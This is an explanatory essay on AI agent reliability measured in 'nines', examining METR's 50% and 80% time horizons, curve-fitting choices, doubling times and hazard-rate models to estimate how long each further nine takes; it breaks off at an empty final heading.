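# Whether each additional nine of AI task reliability takes as long as the last

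## What is a nine of reliability, and what would it mean for each to take as long as the last?

Engineers often describe a system's reliability by counting the nines in its success rate. A web service that answers 99% of requests correctly has two nines, one that answers 99.9% has three, and each further nine means a tenth as many failures. People who build AI systems have adopted this measure, partly because percentages near 100% make large differences in reliability look small. For example, going from 98% to 99% halves the failure rate.

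The AI systems discussed here are mostly agents. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. For example, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on τ-bench, where the agent handles refunds and booking changes for an airline's simulated passengers. The failure rate is the share of attempts that fail.

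How soon anyone can leave such an agent unsupervised depends on how fast the failure rate falls. Some people who build and study AI expect each nine to take about as long as the one before. Others expect rare, hard cases to slow progress. People mean several different things when they say each nine takes as long as the last.

### Counting nines

If f is the failure rate, the number of nines is −log₁₀(f), so a 50% success rate is 0.30 nines, 80% is 0.70, 90% is 1 and 99% is 2. Halving the failure rate adds 0.30 nines wherever the system starts, and one full nine takes 3.32 halvings. A system that halved its failure rate every year would therefore need about three years and four months per nine.

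The same gain in percentage points adds far more nines when reliability is already high. *Nines of Reliability*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, calculates that going from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 nines, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.301, about 25 times as much. Measuring in nines can also change which improvement looks most important. In 2026 an engineer writing in O'Reilly Radar described a program in which a language model played blackjack by written strategies. Over a series of fixes, the share of hands that passed the program's checks rose from 31% to 94%. The article treats the jump from 48% to 79% as the biggest, which is true in percentage points, but it added only 0.39 nines. The final change, from 84% to 94%, added 0.43 nines and involved only switching to a different model.

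### Equal work, or ten times the work

Most writers who apply the idea to AI trace it to Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy recalled that the Tesla team got through two or perhaps three nines in about five years.

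Taken literally, that is somewhere between 20 and 30 months per nine. The figure is shaky because it comes from one product, and Karpathy was unsure of the count and did not say what the nines measured (miles, trips, or something else). Patel objected that self-driving took so long because its engineers had to build basic perception and common sense from nothing, whereas today's models already have them. Karpathy doubted how much of this today's models really provide, and added that software is in some ways harder, since driving is only one of the thousands of things people do. If Patel is right, the first nine in a new field has become easy to reach, though not necessarily the third.

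Other engineers have the same intuition. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) draws on experience with high-integrity software to argue that getting from 90% to 99% is as hard as getting to 90%, and that getting from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard. Gorman is arguing against managers who see a system at 90% and budget a tenth of the original time and money for the rest.

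In The Technium's *The March of Nines*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reports as workplace folklore that each nine takes as much work as the last, then adds that some technologists say it takes ten times as much in some cases. If the first nine takes one unit of work, four nines take 4 units under the equal-work rule and 1,111 under the tenfold rule. Kelly argues that doing more of the same does not reach the next nine. Moving a service from 99.9% to 99.99% uptime takes new layers of redundancy, new monitoring and a reorganised company, and people resist these changes because the present way is working well. Yet Kelly's own forecast for the self-driving company Waymo is nearer to equal work than to the tenfold rule. He expects it to need at least another decade and another $25 billion, after roughly $25 billion already spent.

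*Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's book on running large services, gives a higher figure still. It says an increment of reliability "may cost 100x more than the previous increment", though it does not tie that figure to exactly one nine. Experienced people have therefore put the ratio between successive steps at 1, 10 and 100, but none of them gives data for it. Their figures reflect how the work felt on different kinds of system, and establish little more than that later nines take substantial effort.

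### From work to calendar time

Karpathy described the work involved, and Kelly mentioned both time and money. AI forecasters want dates, and getting dates from a claim about effort requires a further assumption about how fast effort grows.

If each nine takes 100 engineer-years of work, a team that stays at 50 people gains a nine every two years. If the team instead has 50 people in its first year, 100 in its second and 200 in its third, the first nine takes 18 months, the second takes 9 and the third takes 6. So someone who takes Karpathy's remark about equal work per nine at face value, and expects investment in AI to keep rising, should expect each nine to take less time than the last.

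Computing, the processing that goes into training and running models, needs separate treatment. "The same computing per nine" could mean the same amount each time or the same multiple each time. The multiple is the more natural reading, because the formulas that researchers fit to error and computing are usually power laws. If each nine needs k times the computing of the one before, and available computing grows g-fold a year, then

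years per nine = log(k) / log(g).

With k = 10 and computing growing fourfold a year, each nine takes 1.7 years. If growth slows to twofold a year, each takes 3.3 years. Kelly's tenfold rule is thus compatible with evenly spaced nines if resources grow exponentially, but not on a flat budget.

Measuring effort also requires deciding whose effort counts. The blackjack engineer's best single gain in nines took almost no work on the program, because the company that trained the new model had done the work. A firm that only uses AI may gain nines with each model release, whatever it spends on its own engineering. For the rest of the argument, "each nine takes as long as the last" refers to calendar time, measured as the years it takes for the failure rate on a fixed set of tasks to fall tenfold, whoever does the work.

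### Three curves through the same two points

Imagine a system that went from 90% to 99% in two years. At least three simple curves pass through those two points.

The first is a steady exponential, in which the failure rate f falls by the same fraction every year, so f = 0.1 × 10^(−t/2), with t in years since the system reached 90%. The second is a power law in elapsed time, in which the failure rate falls tenfold each time the total time since work began grows by a fixed multiple. If work began one year before the system reached 90%, the total tripled, from one year to three, during the first tenfold fall, so f = 0.1 × (t + 1)^(−2.1). The third has an error floor, a failure rate that the current kind of progress does not get below. With the floor at 0.5%, f = 0.005 + 0.095 × 19^(−t/2).

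| | Steady exponential | Power law in elapsed time | Error floor of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at 0 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| At 1 year | 3.2% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| At 2 years | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At 4 years | 0.1% | 0.34% | 0.53% |
| At 8 years | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.50% |
| Time from 99% to 99.9% | 2 years | 6 years | never |
| Time from 99.9% to 99.99% | 2 years | 18 years | never |

Only the exponential fits the claim that each nine takes as long as the last. The power law resembles Kelly's warning, since its third nine takes six years after the first two took three years in total. But that result depends heavily on the starting date. If work had begun ten years before the system reached 90%, a power law would give 2.4 and 2.9 years for the next two nines, which is hard to distinguish from a steady pace. A floor can come from tasks that no current method can do, or from errors in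 the benchmark, since a correct agent can fail a task whose answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

The three curves look much alike while the data are coming in. At one year, their success rates lie between 96.8% and 97.7%, and chance alone moves a score on a 500-task benchmark by about as much as that gap. Even at four years, when the forecasts have fully diverged, the 500 tasks would produce on average half a failure under the exponential, about two under the power law and between two and three under the floor. Telling the curves apart would take thousands of attempts on tasks with very few scoring errors.

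### Steps, tasks and what stays fixed

A success rate per step differs from a success rate per task, but writers on the march of nines use the two interchangeably. If a task has n independent steps, each succeeds with probability p, and all of them must succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calculates that 100 steps at 0.99 each give a task success rate of 37%, so two nines per step amount to 0.2 nines per task.

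Under this formula, steady gains in per-step reliability produce uneven gains in task reliability. For the same 100-step task, raising p from 90% to 99% lifts the success rate from almost zero to 37%, a gain of 0.2 nines. Raising p to 99.9% lifts it to 90%, a gain of 0.8 nines. After that, each nine per step adds very nearly one nine per task. An observer who saw only task scores would think progress had sped up, even though per-step reliability was still gaining nines at the same rate.

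*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to calculate how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. An agent that is 90% reliable per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% per step, the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Gains that look trivial in a test of single steps multiply the length of task an agent can finish, so some researchers prefer to track that length, the time horizon, directly.

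Real agents do not follow the formula closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline, because an agent can notice an error and recover, and because one error can make the next more or less likely. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested this on chains of up to 20 linked software subtasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when given them individually. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Some of the gap may come from the grading, since a chain's grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps that result depends on. The other likely cause is that a model that succeeds at the early subtasks in a given software environment tends to succeed at the later ones. Either way, researchers have to measure nines per task directly, because they cannot calculate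 them by multiplying the success rates of individual steps.

The number of nines depends on the unit, even where the formula causes no problems. Kelly puts the rate for human drivers at about one injury collision per million miles, which is six nines per mile but five nines per ten-mile trip. Changing the unit in this way shifts every measurement by about the same amount, so it doesn't affect the time per nine as long as failures are rare and every measurement uses the same unit.

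A change in the tasks is more serious. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If a tenth of its work is hard, it fails 5.1% of the time and has 1.3 nines. If the hard share falls to a fiftieth, it has almost 2 nines, even though the agent hasn't improved. The mix probably drifts the other way, because people give harder work to better agents, so the reliability users see can stay flat while the agent improves on every kind of task. The scoring can change too. In the O'Reilly Radar blackjack program, the engineer dropped the hands that required splitting a pair, which the model played badly. The jump from 48% to 79% came from replacing a faulty automatic judge that had been rejecting correct play. Both changes were sensible, but they mean that the 31% and 94% scores come from different tests.

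As Rabanser and colleagues explain, classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition assumes an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded range of conditions. Agents in open use have none of these. They encounter web pages and instructions that no designer listed in advance, and they can reach a correct result by an unsafe route. "Time per nine" therefore has a definite value only once somebody has fixed the set of tasks, the conditions and the scoring rule, and it may well differ for another set of tasks.

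## Has the gap between 50 per cent and 80 per cent time horizons narrowed?

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on a standard set of software tasks, with standard conditions and scoring, and has published results for new models since March 2025. For each model, it reports the task lengths at which the model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, called its time horizons. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

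Both horizons have grown many times over, but the 80% horizon does not seem to have grown faster than the 50% horizon, as it would have to for the gap to narrow. METR's published figures show the gap widening. The 50% horizon was 5.5 times the 80% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5, in August 2025, and about 10 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Most of that widening disappears under other reasonable analyses of the same data, though, and the ratio has most likely stayed somewhere around 5.

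### From test runs to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it measures new models, describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with instructions and a program that can score the result. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. In January 2026, METR moved from its original suite of 170 tasks to Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228, and increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

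METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. These people have about five years' experience on average but no prior context for the tasks, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and it would probably take less for someone who already knows the code. For the 29% of tasks without a valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate.

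METR then runs the agent on each task about six times, independently, and marks every run as a pass or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the predicted success rate, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. It picks the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

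80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on β, the slope of the fitted curve. The ratio is 2 when β = 2, 4 when β = 1, and about 10 when β = 0.6. METR reads both horizons off the same curve instead of estimating the 80% horizon separately. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) pointed out that a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve's two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom independently. METR described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought.

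An 80% horizon of one hour means that a model succeeds at about 80% of attempts across a mix of one-hour tasks, not that it has an 80% chance on each one. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the failure comes from particular tasks that the model never completes.

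If failures struck at a constant rate per minute of human work, as they would under the formula for independent steps, pⁿ, the ratio of the 50 per cent horizon to the 80 per cent horizon would be log(0.5)/log(0.8), or 3.1, for every model. METR's estimates are all higher, which means that success falls off more gradually with task length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that the curve of success against task length cannot by itself show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because the curve compares different tasks of different lengths. It describes the course of a single task only if the opening stretch of a long task goes just like a short task of that length, and this assumption failed in the paper's test on a controlled task.

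### The published pairs

The pairs for 2025 come from METR's report on GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the report's main figures. A March 2026 note by METR gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% figure below is approximate because it is worked back from a table of corrections in that note.

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied slope β |
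|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1.0 | 1h 32m | 20m | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 2h 17m | 25m | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m | about 10 | 0.60 |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon went through about 2.4 doublings and the 80% horizon about 1.5. For someone who wanted to hand over work at 80% reliability, progress was fast but much slower than the headline chart suggested. Even if the ratio between the two horizons had stayed constant, success on tasks of any fixed length would have risen, because both horizons were getting longer.

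The rows are not strictly comparable, because the task suite changed between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 and METR corrected a mistake in its fit in March 2026. An extra term had made every model's curve slightly too flat, which lowered 80% horizons in general, and those of earlier models most. The 2025 figures predate the correction, so the ratios for o3 and GPT-5 are probably a little too high, and correcting them would make the later widening look bigger. It is unclear from these figures whether the change of suite raised or lowered the ratio.

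The uncertainty about each horizon is also large compared with the gap. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the best models having nearly saturated the benchmark. According to *How to game the METR plot* (2025), METR's 2025 data included only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that contained the 50% horizons of that year's best models.

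METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, which implies a roughly constant ratio between the two horizons. Three pairs of horizons, one of them from a different task suite, are too few to overturn that. But the jump in the ratio from 5.5 to 10 is big enough to need an explanation.

### Failures on easy tasks

Tasks far shorter than either horizon are part of the explanation. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success counts ten times as much against the fit as a failure where it predicted 50%. A flatter curve reduces this penalty by predicting a slightly lower success rate on easy tasks. It also shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon, pushing the latter into a range where METR has too few tasks to constrain it well.

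METR tested how much this matters by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though a model with that record would be strictly better than the real one. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, which brought the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon down to between 4 and 4.5.

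Unless the tasks themselves are broken, the short-task failures are real, and they matter to anyone counting nines. An agent that fails one easy task in fifty has less than two nines on easy tasks, however long its time horizon. But short-task failures are poor evidence about the task length at which success drops to 80%, and METR fits its curve as if they were good evidence.

A few long tasks can have a similar effect. METR makes about 15% of its suite public, and when it left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by almost five hours, or 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research problems. On four of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in between 0% and 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the gains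 are genuine. On the private tasks alone, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon works out at about 8.

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One capped success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Another used a curve from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Several smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The published gap is therefore towards the wide end of the range consistent with the data.

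### One slope for every model

One of METR's alternatives gives every model the same slope and lets only h differ. To compare it with the others, METR hid one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and predicted the results on the hidden ones. The shared slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures.

Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), have since confirmed this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks, and the shared slope predicted better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

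The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/β), so if β is the same for every model, the ratio is too. The method that predicts best therefore assumes a constant gap. That doesn't prove that the gap has been constant. METR interprets the result as showing that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than it is worth, and that noise could easily hide a modest change in the true slopes. But the result does make Opus 4.6's unusually flat curve weak evidence of a trend. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 35 minutes. The ratio is about 5.2, slightly below GPT-5's published 5.5.

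### Errors in the human times

Errors in the task lengths would distort even a perfect curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. With random errors of this size, agents fail some tasks labelled as one hour because they really take four, and pass some labelled as ten hours because they really take three. The fitted success rate then falls less steeply with task length than it should, which makes the gap between the horizons look wider.

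METR estimated the size of the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The table gives its results for Opus 4.6 under four of the curves. The ratios before adjustment are again worked back from METR's rounded percentages.

| Curve | Ratio before adjustment | Adjusted 50% horizon | Adjusted 80% horizon | Adjusted ratio |
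|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own slope (METR's standard fit) | about 10 | 7h 38m | 1h 16m | 6.0 |
| Own slope, success capped at 99.5% | about 9 | 7h 04m | 1h 25m | 5.0 |
| Survival curve | about 10 | 6h 49m | 1h 14m | 5.5 |
| Shared slope | about 5 | 7h 51m | 1h 30m | 5.2 |

Before the adjustment, the four curves give ratios of the 50% to the 80% horizon that differ by a factor of two. After it, all four ratios are between 5 and 6. This agreement is the strongest reason to think that Opus 4.6's true ratio is closer to 5 than to 10. METR warns against relying on the exact numbers, because adding the same amount of error again sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

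The adjustment also raises earlier models' 80% horizons while barely changing their 50% horizons, so the ratios for o3 and GPT-5 would fall slightly too. The gap may therefore still have widened slightly since 2025, but none of these analyses suggests that it has narrowed.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to METR's final results. The original method treats each human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Allowing for the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals on horizons by 14%, and counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

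If every human time is too long by the same factor, both horizons shift by that factor, but their ratio and the doubling time stay the same. An error that grows with task length would distort both the ratio and the doubling time. For example, if METR's stronger engineers tended to take the harder tasks, their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer but leave short tasks unaffected, compressing the long end of the time scale. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

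### The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with time. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range of task lengths but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

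Their curves predicted better than the shared-slope version of METR's on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of those models, the new 50% horizon falls outside METR's original confidence interval. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch barely changes the ratio of about 5 that the shared slope gives for Opus 4.6.

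The flat stretch complicates comparisons with older AI models, because within it a small drop in difficulty corresponds to a large drop in human time. In Nguyen and Fithian's simpler model, going from 50% to 80% success always requires the same drop in difficulty. An AI model with a 50% horizon of 15 minutes may therefore have to go down to tasks of a minute or two before it succeeds 80% of the time, while one whose horizons both lie beyond 30 minutes needs a smaller proportional drop in task length. The ratio between the two horizons would then have narrowed as AI models left the flat stretch, even if nothing about their reliability had changed. If someone found that the gap had shrunk since 2023, this would be the first explanation to rule out.

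The same could happen again with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with human time beyond the 30 hours that METR's tasks covered. If difficulty levelled off or rose sharply there, the ratio between the two horizons would change for future models, but the change would be weak evidence of how reliable they were.

### How fast both horizons are growing

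The growth rate is better established than the gap. METR originally estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR suspected at the time that growth had sped up in 2024, but had only six data points. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR introduced its larger task suite in January 2026, the data from 2024 onwards gave a doubling time of about four months. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* rounded this to tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward on tasks with checkable answers) already used a large share of companies' computing.

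Other researchers doubted that the growth was exponential. In February 2026 Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the horizons, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off. METR uses the same kind of curve to relate success to task length, but Ge and colleagues fitted theirs against calendar time, so it implies a ceiling on how long horizons can get. METR's general response to such fits is that it has seen no slowdown in growth. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

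METR's argument about ceilings is sound, but it also limits what the exponential fit can establish. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four plausible trends to METR's data. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also contends that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, compared with the factor of two that METR found by changing the curve.

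New measurements are a better test than any fit to old ones. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

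A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase a year. The doubling time had not lengthened by November, as it should have if growth had started to level off by February or had slowed with reinforcement learning as expected. However, the new figure is based on different tasks from the old one, and METR had to estimate how long most of them take humans. METR also found that models did worse on work that calls for judgement, so the trend applies to tasks with checkable answers.

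Faisal gives no 80% horizon to match the 50% horizon of a working week. If the 50% horizon is about 5 times the 80% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. If the ratio is about 10, as in METR's standard fit for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 4 hours. At the current pace, horizons double in less than four months, so the difference between these two estimates is less than four months of progress.

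## How long would each further nine take if time horizons keep doubling?

If the 50% horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate and stays a fixed multiple of the 80% horizon, METR's curve implies that each nine takes as long as the last. At the latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, each nine would take roughly 15 to 20 months. But this extends the curve well past the success rates that METR can measure, and other curves with the same 50% and 80% horizons give quite different times for the second and third nines.

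### From doublings to nines

The derivation is easiest with odds. A model's failure odds are its chance of failing divided by its chance of succeeding, so a model that succeeds 90% of the time has failure odds of 1/9. Rearranging METR's formula for a task of length t gives

failure odds = (t/h)^β,

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Every doubling of h divides these odds by 2^β, so a tenfold cut takes log₂(10)/β doublings. If D is the doubling time,

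time per nine = D × 3.32/β.

If D and β stay constant, each further nine takes the same amount of time. The formula is slightly off at lower success rates, where the odds of failure differ from the failure rate. Going from 90% to 99% means cutting the odds of failure by a factor of 11, which takes 4% longer than the formula gives.

The slope follows from the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. The published ratio for GPT-5 was 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit gave about 10, but most reanalyses put it near 5.

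| Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | Doublings per nine | Months per nine if D = 3.6 months | If D = 4.3 months | If D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 14 | 17 | 27 |
| 5.5 | 4.1 | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 20 | 24 | 39 |

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and the 4.3-month doubling time from METR's January 2026 update. Because time horizons now double faster, METR's curve implies that recent nines took less time than earlier ones.

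The formula does not include task length, so long tasks gain nines at the same pace as short ones, only later. A task ten times as long reaches any given success rate 3.3 doublings later, which is a year at the current pace. If the ratio is 5.5, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would fail about 5% of one-hour tasks, and it would take another 10 months for models to succeed at 99% of them. If the ratio is 10, the model would fail about 10%, and reaching 99% would take another 20 months.

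Nguyen and Fithian's second model provides a check that does not depend on how long tasks take humans. It gives each AI a single ability score, measured in log-odds. If that score rises by the same amount every month, the odds of failing any given task fall by the same factor every month, so each nine takes equally long. After a simple rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so ability has risen roughly in a straight line. This is good evidence of a steady pace at middling success rates, but weaker evidence about the third nine, because the model assumes that log-odds behave the same way at high success rates.

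### How much depends on the slope

The doubling time is the better established of the two numbers, but a falling slope could slow the nines even while horizons kept doubling.

METR's published fits for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, models released six months apart, imply that the failure rate on one-hour tasks fell from about 34% to 19%. On one-minute tasks, they imply failure rates of 1.8% for GPT-5 and 2.0% for Opus 4.6, so the longer horizon brought no gain. However, the two fits use different versions of the task suite. A single slope shared by all models also predicts best, and with that slope the one-minute figure for Opus 4.6 drops to about 0.5%. The estimated failure rate on very short tasks therefore differs fourfold depending on whether the slope has really fallen.

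An earlier METR study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), suggests that the slope is fairly stable on software tasks. The slope averaged about 0.6 per doubling of task length on METR's own suite, which equals 0.87 on the scale used here and implies a horizon ratio of 5.0 and 3.8 doublings per nine. It was about the same for weak and strong models on METR's tasks, on competitive programming and on a mock mathematics contest. It got flatter as models approached the top of two other benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of questions about videos, where the best models did not do much worse on longer tasks.

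When the slope is very flat, each nine can take years even if horizons double quickly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded AI output on thousands of text-based tasks from their own occupations. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, which gives a slope β of about 0.12. The task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's suite, but at that slope a nine takes 28 doublings, or more than six years.

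Mertens and colleagues also estimated directly that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which means 7 to 9 years per nine. The direct estimate is longer partly because models still failed 30% to 40% of these tasks, and at that level the failure rate falls more slowly than the odds of failure. The time per nine can't be estimated from the horizon's doubling time alone, because when success declines only slowly with task length, a small gain in success lengthens the horizon a lot.

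Self-driving has a longer doubling time. METR found that the time between failures of Tesla's system doubled about 0.6 times a year. If failures happen at a constant rate per mile, each doubling halves the failure rate on a trip of fixed length, and a nine takes about five and a half years. Karpathy's recollection implies a much shorter 20 to 30 months per nine, though he may have been counting nines of something else.

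### Why Ord gave up the constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Ord assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however far it has got. Success then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

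success rate = 2^(−t/h).

In this model, as in the formula for independent steps, pⁿ, a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. When failures are rare, doubling the 50% horizon, h, halves the failure rate, so each further nine takes 3.3 doublings. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and each nine after that makes the horizon ten times shorter. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, models would succeed at 99% of tasks of a given length about four years after they succeeded at 50%, and each further nine would take two more years. If horizons double every 3.6 months, each nine would take one year.

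There were already signs that this was too simple. The people who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would put their success at 12 hours below 1%. (Ord's essay gives about 6%, but that figure halves the success rate with each doubling of length, when the formula squares it.)

Ord changed position in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which has one more adjustable number than Ord's curve:

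success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the overall scale of the horizon and k sets how the hazard rate changes. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explains that a better fit alone would prove little, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord was persuaded that hazard rates decline because k was significantly below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6.

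When failures are rare, the Weibull failure probability is close to (t/λ)^k, so each further nine takes 3.32/k doublings of the time horizon. If k is 0.6, that is 5.5 doublings, or 20 months at the current pace. Hamilton found that k changed little as models improved. The gains came from increases in λ, which lower the hazard rate by the same factor throughout a task. The Weibull model therefore also implies that each nine takes as long as the last, though each takes longer than Ord first estimated.

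For people, Hamilton estimated k at 0.37, which would mean 9 doublings per nine. People do better than an AI agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. If agents became more like people in this respect, they would gain nines on short tasks more slowly.

A k below 1 may not describe what happens inside a task. Ord pointed out in 2025 that combining easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard rate, gives a curve whose hazard rate appears to fall, and so does combining more and less able people. Estimates for single models are also noisy. Ord expected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like k, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. Its k was similar to other models', and Ord could not explain why.

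### Errors that lead to more errors

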